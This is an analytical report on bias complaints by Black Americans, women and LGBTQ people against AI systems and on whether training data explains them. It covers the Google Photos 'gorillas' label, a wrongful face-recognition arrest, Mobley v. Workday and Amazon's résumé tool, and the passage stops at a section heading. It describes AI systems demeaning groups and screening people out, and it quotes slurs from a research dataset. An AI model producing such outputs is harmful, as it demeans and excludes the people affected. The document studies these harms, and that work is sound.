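# Racial, gender and sexual-orientation bias complaints against AI systems and the evidence on their training-data origins

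## What the complaints allege and how models learn from data

Since the early 2010s, Black Americans, feminists and LGBTQ people have complained that AI systems treat their groups as deviant or inferior, and many blame the data the systems learn from. In *#TravelingWhileTrans, Design Justice, and Escape from the Matrix of Domination* (2020), Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary trans design scholar then at MIT, describes how a body scanner at Detroit's airport highlighted their groin as an anomaly in June 2017, after which a security officer searched them by hand. Costanza-Chock blames both the screen, which makes the operator choose Male or Female, and a dataset of body shapes, because their body departs from its norm under either choice.

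Some complaints allege that a system treats members of a group as abnormal. Others concern rank, as when a hiring program scores women's résumés below men's, or performance, as when face-analysis software makes more mistakes on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men. People, including researchers, often use "bias" for all three without distinguishing them. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language software and found "racial bias" used for quite different things. Some papers used it for the treatment of text that mentions Black people, as when a model placed names common among African Americans closer to unpleasant words. Others used it for the treatment of text that Black people write, as when toxicity detectors scored tweets in African American English (the dialect, with its own regular grammar, that many Black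 Americans speak) as more offensive. The complaints also need different evidence, because a system can perform badly for a group without portraying it badly, and the reverse. A speech recogniser can fail a group without portraying it at all, and a chatbot that describes gay people as sick can still work equally well for everyone who types into it.

A complaint is documented when it comes from a named person or organisation, identifies the system, and is backed by a saved output or filing that others can check, such as a screenshot, transcript or court paper. The scanner complaint names the complainant and identifies the machine, but the picture printed with it comes from a 2016 source, so the record of that day is the complainant's own testimony. Formal filings undercount such experiences. When the news organisation ProPublica asked transgender and gender-nonconforming people about airport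 screening, 174 replied and only 14 said they had filed a complaint with the Transportation Security Administration, Gizmodo reported. The respondents were not a random sample, so 8% is a poor estimate of the share of all trans travellers who file, but the number of filings is clearly only a minimum for the number of such experiences.

Organisations tend to make broader complaints. GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group, objects in *Build for Everyone* (2026) to AI systems whose training data "wrongfully positions LGBTQ lives as 'fringe'". This is a claim about cause, which a screenshot of a system's output cannot confirm or refute.

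### Two kinds of harm

An AI system can cause representational harm through how it portrays a group, for instance with a demeaning label or a stereotype, and allocative harm by withholding something, such as a job, a loan or medical care. Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and others introduced this distinction in 2017. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates it with a search engine that shows advertisements about criminal records beside African American names. The harm is allocative if this leads to discrimination against loan applicants, but even if it never does, the engine has caused representational harm by repeating a racial stereotype.

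Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, divide representational harm more finely, with example sentences from a machine-generated dataset:

- Stereotyping treats the members of a group as alike, and as different from other people, in some trait that supposedly makes them genuine members ("Gay men are not very masculine").
- Demeaning lowers a group by setting it apart, without offering the trait as a badge of membership. "Obviously bisexuals are messed up" is their example, and it is the abnormality charge in its plainest form.
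- Erasure flattens differences that matter socially, as when a text denies that bisexuality exists.

Corvi and colleagues also distinguish a system's output from its effects in the world. They hold that the harm is the entrenchment of a social hierarchy, and that it occurs at the moment of output. A claim of representational harm is therefore partly true by definition, since nobody has to show that a reader came to think less of bisexual people. The further claim that the output changed readers' beliefs does need evidence.

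Poor performance doesn't fit neatly under either allocative or representational harm. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022), a review of 172 articles and frameworks, puts it in its own category, quality-of-service harm. Poor performance begins to overlap with allocative harm when people need the failing service. Most readers probably think of allocative harm first, but by 2020 researchers on language software had hardly measured it. Of the 146 papers that Blodgett and colleagues read, 30 gave allocative harm as a motive and four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

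### From collection to use

Training data is the text, images or records from which a model learns patterns. The model is a very large formula, and training adjusts the numbers in it until its outputs fit the examples.

To build a chatbot, a company first copies text from websites, books and other sources, and its choice of sources helps determine who is represented in the data. A filter, which is a word list or a program, then removes some documents before training. A crude word list can remove a group's own writing along with the abuse aimed at it. Paid annotators label examples as toxic or harmless and rate a model's answers as good or bad. Companies use these labels and ratings to build filters and, later, to correct the model.

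Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word that came next gets a higher probability. Repeating this over a very large collection of text teaches the model grammar and facts, and also which kinds of people usually appear in which roles. Post-training then uses chosen examples and ratings to shape how the model answers. Once the model is in use, the company may add a guardrail, a program that blocks some inputs or outputs, and customers may use the model for tasks that its developers never tested.

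To build a smile detector or a hiring model, developers collect examples that each carry a label, such as "this face is smiling" or "this applicant was suitable", and train the model to reproduce those labels.

Developers now train models partly on text that earlier models generated, and GLAAD warns that errors may accumulate from one generation of models to the next.

Suresh and Guttag think "biased data" too loose a phrase for everything that can go wrong along this path. They list six sources of harm:

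- the state of the world that the data records
- the sampling of people from it
- the choice of what to measure
- the lumping of unlike groups into one model
- unrepresentative tests
- use for a purpose the model was not built for

*Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) uses a later version of their scheme, which adds "learning bias", meaning modelling choices that amplify gaps in performance. Several items on that longer list are unrelated to training data.

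### Dominant groups and the unmarked default

Complainants often say that a dominant group's data shaped a system. They may mean that the group appears most in the data, that it wrote most of the data, or that its members filtered and labelled the data. One of these can be true without the others. Men could write most of a collection in which women appear on every page, and mostly white annotators could rate the offensiveness of tweets written by Black users. A remedy can therefore fail to address the complaint. Adding photographs of Black women, for example, changes who appears in the data but not who labels it.

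Gebru (2020), in *Race and Gender*, uses "dominance" more broadly, to mean the position of the people who hold power in a place and build its technology. Her examples are white people in the United States and Han Chinese people in China. This power may well explain who appears in the data, who writes it and who labels it. But the power belongs to institutions, and counting what is in a dataset can't confirm or refute its role.

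The unmarked default is the kind of person people assume when they have no details, and they name everyone else as an exception. Costanza-Chock's *Design Practices* (2020), a chapter from the same book as the scanner story, applies this idea to products. Designers tend to imagine users like themselves without noticing. In the United States, that usually means a white, heterosexual man who is not transgender, has no disability, went to college, and owns a smartphone. Products built around him suit other people badly, so fewer of them become users, and the next round of design considers their needs even less. Costanza-Chock calls this a "spiral of exclusion". Hiring a more diverse staff does not automatically end it. According to research the chapter cites, even diverse teams fall back on the same imagined user unless someone specifies who the users are.

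This argument about designers' habits also applies to training data, through ordinary writing. Shelby and colleagues quote the example of text that refers to "women doctors" as if a doctor were otherwise a man. Similarly, writers may mention that a couple is gay but never that a couple is straight, and a model that learns to predict their text will learn that "couple" on its own means a man and a woman. Such writing need not be hostile. The pattern is also hard to find by counting mentions, since a group can be mentioned often and still be treated as the exception. "Female engineer" could appear more often than "male engineer" precisely because writers assume that an engineer is male.

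Blodgett and colleagues point to research on which varieties of a language people treat as unmarked, or ordinary, and which they treat as incorrect or offensive. They note that beliefs about a dialect often become beliefs about its speakers.

### Scarcity

Suppose a training set holds 950 examples from group A and 50 from group B, and training can produce either of two rules. The first is wrong for 2% of group A and 40% of group B, which makes 39 mistakes, or 3.9% of all examples. The second is wrong for 5% of each group, which makes 50 mistakes, or 5%. Training that minimises total error will produce the first rule, despite its high error rate for group B, even if nobody intended this and no example is false.

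The result depends on B's share of the data. If that share is p, the lopsided rule has a total error of 2% × (1 − p) + 40% × p, which reaches 5% when p is 3/38, or about 7.9%. Above that share, the even-handed rule has the lower total error. With 950 examples from each group, the lopsided rule would get 399 of 1,900 wrong, or 21%. Developers can therefore fix this kind of gap by collecting more examples from B or by making each mistake on B count for more.

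The arithmetic assumes that no available rule does well on both groups. A larger model can often fit both, but fifty examples may still be too few to learn from. A representative sample doesn't solve this problem. Suresh and Guttag point out that a group that makes up 5% of the population will also make up 5% of such a sample, and the model will probably be less reliable for that group. They cite ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, of which about 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on it did worse on several categories, including "bridegroom", when the pictures came from countries such as Pakistan or India. That result is consistent with a scarcity of examples, and adding pictures of South Asian weddings and retraining the classifier would test this explanation directly.

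### Association

A model can also learn too well what its text contains. Take a million sentences in which "woman" occurs in 10,000, "nurse" in 2,000, and both together in 80. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, "woman" would turn up in 1% of the "nurse" sentences, which is 20. Pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of how strongly two words go together, is the base-2 logarithm of the observed count over the count expected by chance:

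log2(80 / 20) = 2

A score of zero means that the words occur together as often as chance predicts, each further point means a doubling of that rate, and a negative score means that they occur together less often. A language model does not calculate this score, but it still tends to learn the association in pretraining, because a model that assigns "woman" a 4% probability of appearing in a "nurse" sentence (the actual rate, 80 of 2,000) predicts such text better than one that assigns it 1%.

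Adding text can change the score only if the new text is different in kind. Doubling the collection with more of the same text would give 160 joint sentences where chance predicts 40, and the score would still be 2.

Rare words make the measure unstable. If two words each occur in 10 of a million sentences, chance alone would put them together in only 0.0001 sentences, so one sentence containing both gives a score of about 13. A single hostile page could produce such a score for a small group with an uncommon name. The count also ignores meaning. A sentence denying that homosexuality is a disorder raises the score for "homosexuality" and "disorder" as much as a sentence asserting it. Modern language models use far more context than word pairs and can learn the difference, which is one reason to be careful about inferring a model's behaviour from word counts.

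An association in the data can also be accurate. In 2018 women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies. Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should show that proportion, and note that Google had changed its results to show more women. Because the 5% figure is correct, people who object to seeing it in search results object either to the actual proportion of women CEOs or to a search engine repeating it. Auditing the dataset cannot determine whether they are right.

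### Judgement in the labels

Labels can reflect the judgement of the people who assigned them, and collecting more data may not correct this. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's, and who narrows the gap by adding more pictures of women. Her colleague tries the same fix on a model that uses people's ratings of job candidates to predict who is suitable. His model predicts that fewer women are suitable, and adding data on many more women doesn't change the result.

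The developer's data is a sample of the raters' opinions. Suppose the raters approve 80 of every 100 qualified men and 60 of every 100 qualified women. A model that copies them perfectly will do the same, whether its training data includes a thousand women or a million. It will also look accurate, because the developer checks it against more ratings from the same people.

Many labels are stand-ins like this. Arrests stand in for crimes, and painkiller prescriptions for pain. Gebru describes how a stand-in can reinforce its own bias, using the example of Oakland, California, where survey data suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly but police reports of it clustered in mostly Black neighbourhoods. Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed that PredPol, a program that forecasts where crime will happen, would pick out those same neighbourhoods. Police who follow such a forecast make more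 arrests there, and those arrests become the next round of training data. In a chatbot, bias from labels enters mainly during post-training, where raters' preferences serve as the labels.

### What would count against a data explanation

Some bias comes from a system's design, and changing the training data would not remove it. Gebru discusses gender-recognition programs that can answer only "male" or "female". Such a program will misclassify a nonbinary person however many nonbinary people are in its training set. The Detroit alarm may have resulted from both data and design. More trans bodies in the scanner's reference data might have widened the range it treated as normal, but the operator would still have had to choose between male and female.

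Each explanation predicts that a particular change will narrow the gap between groups, and so each can fail.

| Proposed cause | What should narrow the gap | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | More examples from the group, with equally good labels | The gap stays after balancing, or the model serves an equally rare group well |
| Association | Retraining on text that no longer pairs the group with the trait | The model still makes the pairing, or leans the opposite way from its text |
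| Judgement in the labels | New labels, from other annotators or from a better measurement | New labels leave the gap as it was |
| Design or use | A change to the answer options, training method or guardrail, with the same data | The gap moves only when the data changes |

When a model is skewed in the same direction as its training data, this only suggests that the data caused the skew, since the two may share a cause or match by chance. The strongest evidence comes from retraining the model on altered data with everything else held fixed. If balancing the data doesn't fix the problem, that rules out less than it may seem to, because balancing can fail when a single model doesn't suit any group. Suresh and Guttag give the example of HbA1c, a blood measure used to monitor diabetes, which differs in complex ways across ethnicities and between the sexes. A single model may therefore serve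 patients badly even when every group is equally represented. In that case the problem is the choice of model, not a shortage of data from some groups.

The direction of a bias is also evidence about its origin. If a language model favours women or Black applicants, it is hard to argue that its decisions simply reproduce prejudice in the pretraining text. The bias could still come from post-training examples and ratings, which are also data. A claim that data caused a bias is therefore testable only if it specifies which data and which stage of training.

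Researchers have also studied some possible causes of bias more than others. Nearly all the papers that Blodgett and colleagues reviewed examined systems' predictions, and many examined datasets, but only a few considered task definitions, annotation guidelines or the choice of metric. Such research will find causes in datasets more often than causes in design, regardless of which are more common. Company secrecy also makes causes harder to identify. GLAAD complains that outsiders cannot determine whether newer models have overcome the problems found in older ones unless training data is disclosed. Outsiders can still send a commercial chatbot paired questions and compare how it treats two groups, but to explain any difference they mostly have to work with models whose training data they can see and change.

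## Complaints by Black Americans

Black Americans' best-known complaints about AI concern demeaning search results, photo labels and videos, as well as a wrongful arrest and job applications that software may have screened out. Most of these complaints have good evidence of what happened but much weaker evidence of why.

### Google's results for "black girls"

In 2011 Safiya Noble, then a doctoral student in information science at the University of Illinois, typed "black girls" into Google and found pornography on the first page of results. She wrote a dissertation about such searches and then a book, *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), which contrasts the results for Black girls with those for white girls. Her search for "black on white crimes" led to white supremacist pages full of false claims. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, wrote that a similar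 search had started his radicalization. Noble believes such pages encouraged him, but the only evidence connecting the search to the murders is his own account.

Google held the people who make web pages and the people who search responsible for the results, and its policy was not to edit results by hand unless a page was unlawful. But it did change its ranking, and the query gave different results by the time the book came out. This caused some confusion, and the IEEE, an engineers' association, publicly criticised the book because a search suggested in its blurb didn't return the results described there. The association's outreach historian later admitted that he hadn't read the book, and apologised.

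Noble argues that search engines reflect the prejudices of society and of the people who build them. She also blames commercial interests, since Google let advertisers pay to appear above more relevant results while declining to edit out slurs. Nobody outside Google could test how much each factor contributed. The term "training data" fits this case only loosely, because Google's ranking in 2011 relied heavily on the words in web pages and the links between them. The results probably arose because pornographic sites used the phrase "black girls" as a label and worked hard to rank for it. But Google later got different results by changing its ranking, so its design choices also mattered.

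### Jacky Alciné and the "gorillas" label

On June 28, 2015, Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer in Brooklyn, posted a screenshot from Google Photos, an app that sorts pictures by what they show. The app had put photographs of him and a friend, who is also Black, in an album it had automatically labelled "Gorillas". A Google engineer, Yonatan Zunger, replied on Twitter within hours, and the company said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry".

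Google responded by removing the label. In January 2018, *Wired* ran more than 40,000 animal pictures through Google Photos and got no results for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", though the app found many other animals. The *New York Times* tried again in 2023, and the app still didn't find gorillas. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the underlying model would still make the mistake.

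Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology told the *Times* that the original error happened because the company had trained the app on too few pictures of Black people. They were in a position to know, but this scarcity explanation is their testimony, not the result of retraining the model on more such pictures. Scarcity also doesn't explain why the error was so offensive. Zunger wrote that the app had until recently confused white faces with dogs and seals. But racists have compared Black people to apes for centuries, so the same number of mislabelled photos can do one group far more harm than another.

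### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, on his lawn in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. The Michigan State Police had run a dim still from the shop's security video through face-recognition software, which returned an old driver's licence photo of Williams as a possible match. Detroit officers put that photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the video but never the thief in person, and she picked out Williams.

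The county prosecutor's office dropped the case and apologised. DataWorks Plus, which supplied the software, told the *New York Times* that it did not formally measure its systems' accuracy or bias. Williams sued in 2021 with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Detroit settled in June 2024 for $300,000. The police also agreed not to arrest anyone based on a face-recognition result alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one, and to review their earlier cases.

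The record shows that detectives treated the match as an identification, even though the state police had warned in capital letters in their report that it was only a lead and not grounds for an arrest. The software's role in the error is less clear. Audits have found that many face-recognition programs make more false matches on Black faces, but a blurred still can produce a false match for anyone, and nobody has shown that Williams's race caused this one.

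### Racist videos made with Sora 2

In autumn 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, which generates realistic videos from typed requests. ReShonda Tate, a journalist writing for the Defender Network, a Black news outlet, described a viral clip of an AI-generated Black woman ranting in exaggerated African American English about selling her food benefits. Fox News reported the clip as fact, quoted the woman, and then rewrote the story at the same web address after viewers objected. Tate also described earlier AI-generated videos that caricature Black women as gorillas in blonde wigs and crop tops. Noble told her that AI systems "industrialize" stereotypes as well as reproducing them.

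Tate reports no reply from OpenAI. In October 2025, the company did stop users from generating videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate made a related complaint about disrespectful ones.

These videos differ from the Google Photos label because a user had to ask for them. The wigs and crop tops are so specific that users probably included them in their requests. The benefits clip is harder to judge without the prompt. If the user asked for a Black woman boasting about selling food stamps, the racism came from the user, and OpenAI's guardrails failed to block the request. If the user asked only for "a woman on food stamps" and got a Black woman with a caricatured accent, the model added the stereotype, and its training data is a plausible source. Angelica Renee, a Houston AI ethicist whom Tate interviewed, focuses on enforceable rules for labelling AI videos, which would apply in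 either case.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, a California company whose software employers use to collect and sort job applications, in February 2023. Mobley says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. HR Dive, a trade publication, reported that many rejections came immediately or in the middle of the night, and that he inferred no person had made them. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college. The plaintiffs argue that this could have indicated his race to the software, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

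Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, so Mobley argues that employment law applies to it as the employers' agent. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, found this plausible on the facts he alleged. She reasoned that employers had allegedly handed over to Workday's tools the task of rejecting applicants, which recruiters traditionally do. She distinguished this from software that merely applies an employer's criteria by rote. In the same ruling, she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and allowed those based on disparate impact, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025).

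Disparate impact is the legal claim that a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026), from the law firm Parsons Behle, gives the example of a rule that employees must be able to lift 100 pounds, which excludes more women than men and is illegal unless the business needs it. The Supreme Court first recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress added them to Title VII, the federal job discrimination law, in 1991.

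If a screening tool passes 50 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants, the Black pass rate is 60% of the white rate. Guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978 generally treated a ratio below 80% as evidence of disparate impact. The employer could still defend the tool by showing that it measures something the job requires.

In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, writes that a plaintiff must prove a significant disparity, identify the specific practice at issue, and show that the practice caused the disparity. Mobley would therefore have to prove that the tool caused the disparity, but not why it disfavours a group.

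The plaintiffs blame training data. They allege that Workday's algorithms learn only from a company's current employees, and so favour applicants who resemble them. They also allege that one product, the Workday Assessment Connector, detects when an employer passes over members of a protected group and then recommends fewer of them. In either case, a model would be copying human judgements. Workday disputes the claim. It told the court, without offering evidence, that the Connector only links employers to other companies' AI. It describes another tool, Candidate Skills Match, as a program that extracts skills from a job posting and a résumé and rates the overlap from "strong" to "low". If that description is right, this tool doesn't rate applicants by their resemblance to current employees, although the program that extracts the skills could still be biased.

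#### The rulings of 2025 and 2026

On May 16, 2025, Lin let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, in which other people can choose to join. It covers people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and been denied a recommendation. Workday objected that it makes no recommendations, so the collective would have no members. Lin cited Workday's website, which advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations". The standard at this stage is low, close to plausibility, and the only consequence is that the court notifies people who may want to join. News reports of a "certified" bias case can mislead, because the ruling did not cover race or find that anyone had suffered discrimination.

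In November 2025, Mobley asked to add three more plaintiffs, claims of sex discrimination and claims under California employment law. In March 2026, HR Dive reported, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants. She later refused to let the company appeal that ruling before the case ends.

On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that the plaintiffs could not have the data from Workday's own bias tests. Attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday publicly cites its "rigorous" testing as a defence, so the plaintiffs have to answer that claim without seeing the data behind it.

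Lin's ruling of June 22, 2026 went mostly against Workday. She allowed the California claims even for applicants living elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state. She also revived the disability claim of one plaintiff, Jill Hughes, who alleges that software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. Lin dismissed a race claim by another plaintiff, FaithLinh Rowe, who alleged discrimination against her as an Asian American. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Rowe had not obtained permission to add the claim. The dismissal did not affect Mobley's claim on behalf of Black applicants.

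| Claim | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Race, Black applicants (disparate impact) | Proceeding since July 2024; request for a class action undecided |
| Race, Rowe as an Asian American | Dismissed in June 2026 on procedural grounds |
| Age | Provisional collective since May 2025; Workday has asked the court to dissolve it |
| Disability | Mobley's claim proceeding since 2024, Hughes's since June 2026; request for a class action undecided |
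| Sex | Added after November 2025; request for a class action undecided |
| Intentional discrimination | Dismissed in July 2024 |
| Workday as an employer, for its own hiring | Struck out in June 2026 |

#### Workday's defence and the current dispute

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify class actions covering Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It also says there is no evidence,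 for most people in the age collective, that its AI scored them. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

Workday also says its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". This is a weak reply to a claim of disparate impact, because such claims concern criteria that look neutral. A program that never receives an applicant's race can still mark applicants down for a college, postcode or career gap that is more common in one group.

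Workday's points about causation are stronger. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyse age because the data contains no ages. Workday also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If so, the rejections alone are poor evidence against the software. But the plaintiffs joined the lawsuit because employers had turned them down, so their declarations would probably describe rejections from both groups of employers. A better test would be whether the gap between Black and white applicants' success rates differs between employers that used the features and those that did not.

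### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Mobley's remaining race claim rests on disparate impact, a theory the federal government has stopped enforcing. On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) argues that the theory violates equal treatment because it pushes employers to balance their results by race. Civil rights groups reply that without it, practices that exclude people for no good reason become lawful unless someone can prove intent to discriminate. According to *Trump’s Executive Order*, a critique by the civil rights coalition The Leadership Conference, the administration pushed agencies to drop pending cases and to ask courts to lift orders the agencies had already won.

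The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, supported Mobley earlier in his case but then stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether the agency's reading of the law was constitutional, and on June 9, 2026 the department answered that it was not. The opinion seems not to reject all disparate-impact liability under Title VII, although Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports it that way. The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC's Disparate-Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional*, an employment-law blog post, lists three conditions under which the department would still accept such liability: employers need to meet only a low bar to justify a practice, plaintiffs must offer robust proof of causation, and plaintiffs must identify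 an alternative that works equally well.

The opinion does not bind courts, and people can still sue under Title VII and state law. But private plaintiffs no longer have the help of the agency's investigators and lawyers. If judges adopted the department's conditions, the requirement to prove causation would matter most in AI cases, because the vendor holds the model and most of the data.

### What the NAACP and members of Congress ask for

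The NAACP, the oldest large civil rights organisation in the United States, sets out its demands in a resolution, the NAACP's *Ensuring Representation and Eliminating Bias in Artificial Intelligence*. It attributes less accurate and less fair results for Black communities to the underrepresentation of African Americans in training data, and wants legislation to require data sets that represent them adequately. It also asks for:

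- regular government audits of AI systems for racial bias
- diagnostic tools and treatment protocols that work equally well for every racial and ethnic group
- strict regulation of AI in policing, sentencing and parole
- protection for Black performers and writers against unauthorised use and misrepresentation

The NAACP opposes outright the use of AI in housing, lending and other decisions where it risks perpetuating historical injustices.

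The demand for more representative data fits the Google Photos case if the former employees are right about its cause. Including more Black applicants in the data would do little about the problem alleged in *Mobley*, that the software learns from employers' past choices. Audits could detect both problems.

Senator Ed Markey introduced the AI Civil Rights Act in 2024, and he and Representative Yvette Clarke reintroduced it in December 2025. The bill would prohibit algorithms that discriminate, including through disparate impact, in important decisions such as those about jobs, housing, credit and health care. Developers would need independent evaluations before release and further assessments afterwards, and both individuals and governments could sue. Because the bill covers developers directly, someone in Mobley's position would no longer have to prove that the vendor was the employer's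 agent.

### From single cases to rates

A screenshot or a police file can prove that an incident happened. Estimating how often such incidents happen also requires knowing how many people the system has processed, and comparing groups requires that number for each group. Mobley's case has not yet established even a single incident, because no court has determined whether Workday's software scored him.

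Besides Williams, Detroit police are known to have wrongly arrested Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff after face-recognition searches, and all three are Black. But Black people make up more than three-quarters of the city's population. If false matches fell at random on a population that was exactly three-quarters Black, all three victims would be Black 42% of the time (0.75³). Three cases are too few to show whether the software makes more mistakes on Black faces.

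Mobley's 100 rejections could have come from a biased tool or from ordinary bad luck in a crowded market. Citing a Workday witness, the plaintiffs say that people submitted more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024, and that employers made more than 27 million offers, a success rate of about 7.6%. If each application independently had that chance, about one applicant in 2,700 would fail 100 times in a row. At a success rate of 3%, which is plausible for popular jobs, it would be one in 21. One person's applications also aren't independent, since whatever puts off one employer may put off the next. Researchers can distinguish bias from bad luck by sending out résumés that differ only in the applicant's name.

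The number of complaints can also understate the problem. Alciné could see the label on his photographs, but a rejected applicant usually doesn't see a score or learn that a program produced one.

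## Complaints by women and feminist organisations

Women who suspect that hiring software has marked them down usually can't see a score either. A tool that Amazon built and abandoned is an exception, because people who knew the project told a journalist what the software had learned. Women's organisations have tested Facebook's job advertisements from outside, and equality bodies in the Netherlands and France have ruled against its owner, Meta. Other complaints concern layoffs, female-voiced assistants and sexist chatbot answers, and the role of training data varies from complaint to complaint.

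### Amazon's recruiting tool

In October 2018, Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported, citing five people familiar with the tool, that Amazon had begun building programs in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The programs learned from résumés sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for software jobs were not gender-neutral. The programs marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

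The shortage of women doesn't explain the penalty by itself. Suppose 9,000 men and 1,000 women apply, 200 of the women use the word "women's", and the company hires 10% of each sex. The word then appears on 20 of 1,000 successful résumés and 180 of 9,000 unsuccessful ones. That is 2% of both groups, so penalising the word wouldn't help a model predict who gets hired. If the company hires only 5% of the women, the word appears on about 1.1% of successful résumés and 2.1% of unsuccessful ones, so the model would penalise it. Either Amazon had hired women at a lower rate, for good or bad reasons, or the programs favoured résumés that resembled the typical past one. Adding women's résumés would help in the second case but not in the first. Dastin's article doesn't specify what the programs learned to predict.

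Amazon edited the programs to ignore the offending terms, but couldn't be sure they wouldn't sort candidates by sex in other ways. It disbanded the team by early 2017, after executives lost hope in the project. Bias was only part of the reason, since the programs also recommended unqualified people, almost at random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. Nobody has identified an applicant who lost a job because of the tool.

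This complaint is one of the few backed by an insiders' account that traces the outcome to the training data. But that account describes word-scoring programs from the mid-2010s, and newer chatbots have often favoured women in résumé experiments.

*Ni femmes, ni profils "exotiques"* (Boursorama, 2026) reports that former employees of a start-up in Alsace accuse it of designing recruiting software to exclude women, older people and people of African origin. The company denies this. If the accusation is true, the company's instructions caused the exclusion, and better training data would not prevent it.

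### Meta's job advertisements

Early complaints about job ads on Facebook were about whom advertisers chose to target. In 2018 the ACLU and its partners filed charges against Facebook and ten other employers for aiming job ads only at men. Facebook later settled with civil rights groups and stopped advertisers in the United States from targeting job, housing and credit ads by age, gender or postcode. Newer complaints are about delivery, the step after targeting, in which Facebook's own software decides which users see an ad.

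#### How the tests worked

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research and advocacy group, bought job ads in five European countries and targeted them only by location. Its *Automated discrimination* reports that in Germany, 4,864 men and 386 women saw a Facebook ad for truck drivers, while 258 men and 6,456 women saw a simultaneous ad for child care workers. The group didn't expect an even split, since men and women may use Facebook at different rates. But that would affect both ads alike, so it can't explain why one audience was 93% male and the other 96% female.

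Those ads used masculine job titles and pictures of the work. When AlgorithmWatch advertised truck-driving jobs in France with different wording and images, including a photograph of cosmetics, the audience's gender split depended mostly on the image.

For its Dutch test, Global Witness, an international campaign organisation, ran nine Facebook ads between March 22 and April 23, 2023. The ads used gender-neutral wording and images and linked to real vacancies on the job site Indeed. *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) explains that Global Witness specified only that the audience should be adults who lived in the Netherlands or had recently been there. The organisation also had to choose a campaign objective from Facebook's list, and chose the one that shows ads to the people most likely to click on the link.

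| Test | Ads that mostly men saw | Ads that mostly women saw |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2021 | Mechanic 96%, pilot 75% | Nursery nurse 95%, psychologist 77% |
| Netherlands, 2023 | Mechanic 96%, chef 79% | Receptionist 97%, teacher 85% |

The British figures come from an earlier Global Witness investigation. In France, only a quarter of those who saw the pilot ad were women, and only 12% of those who saw the psychologist ad were men, according to Ekklesia, which published Global Witness's announcement. On June 12, 2023, Global Witness and two women's rights organisations, the Dutch Bureau Clara Wichmann and the French Fondation des Femmes, filed complaints with the equality bodies and data protection authorities in the Netherlands and France.

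#### Past clicks as training data

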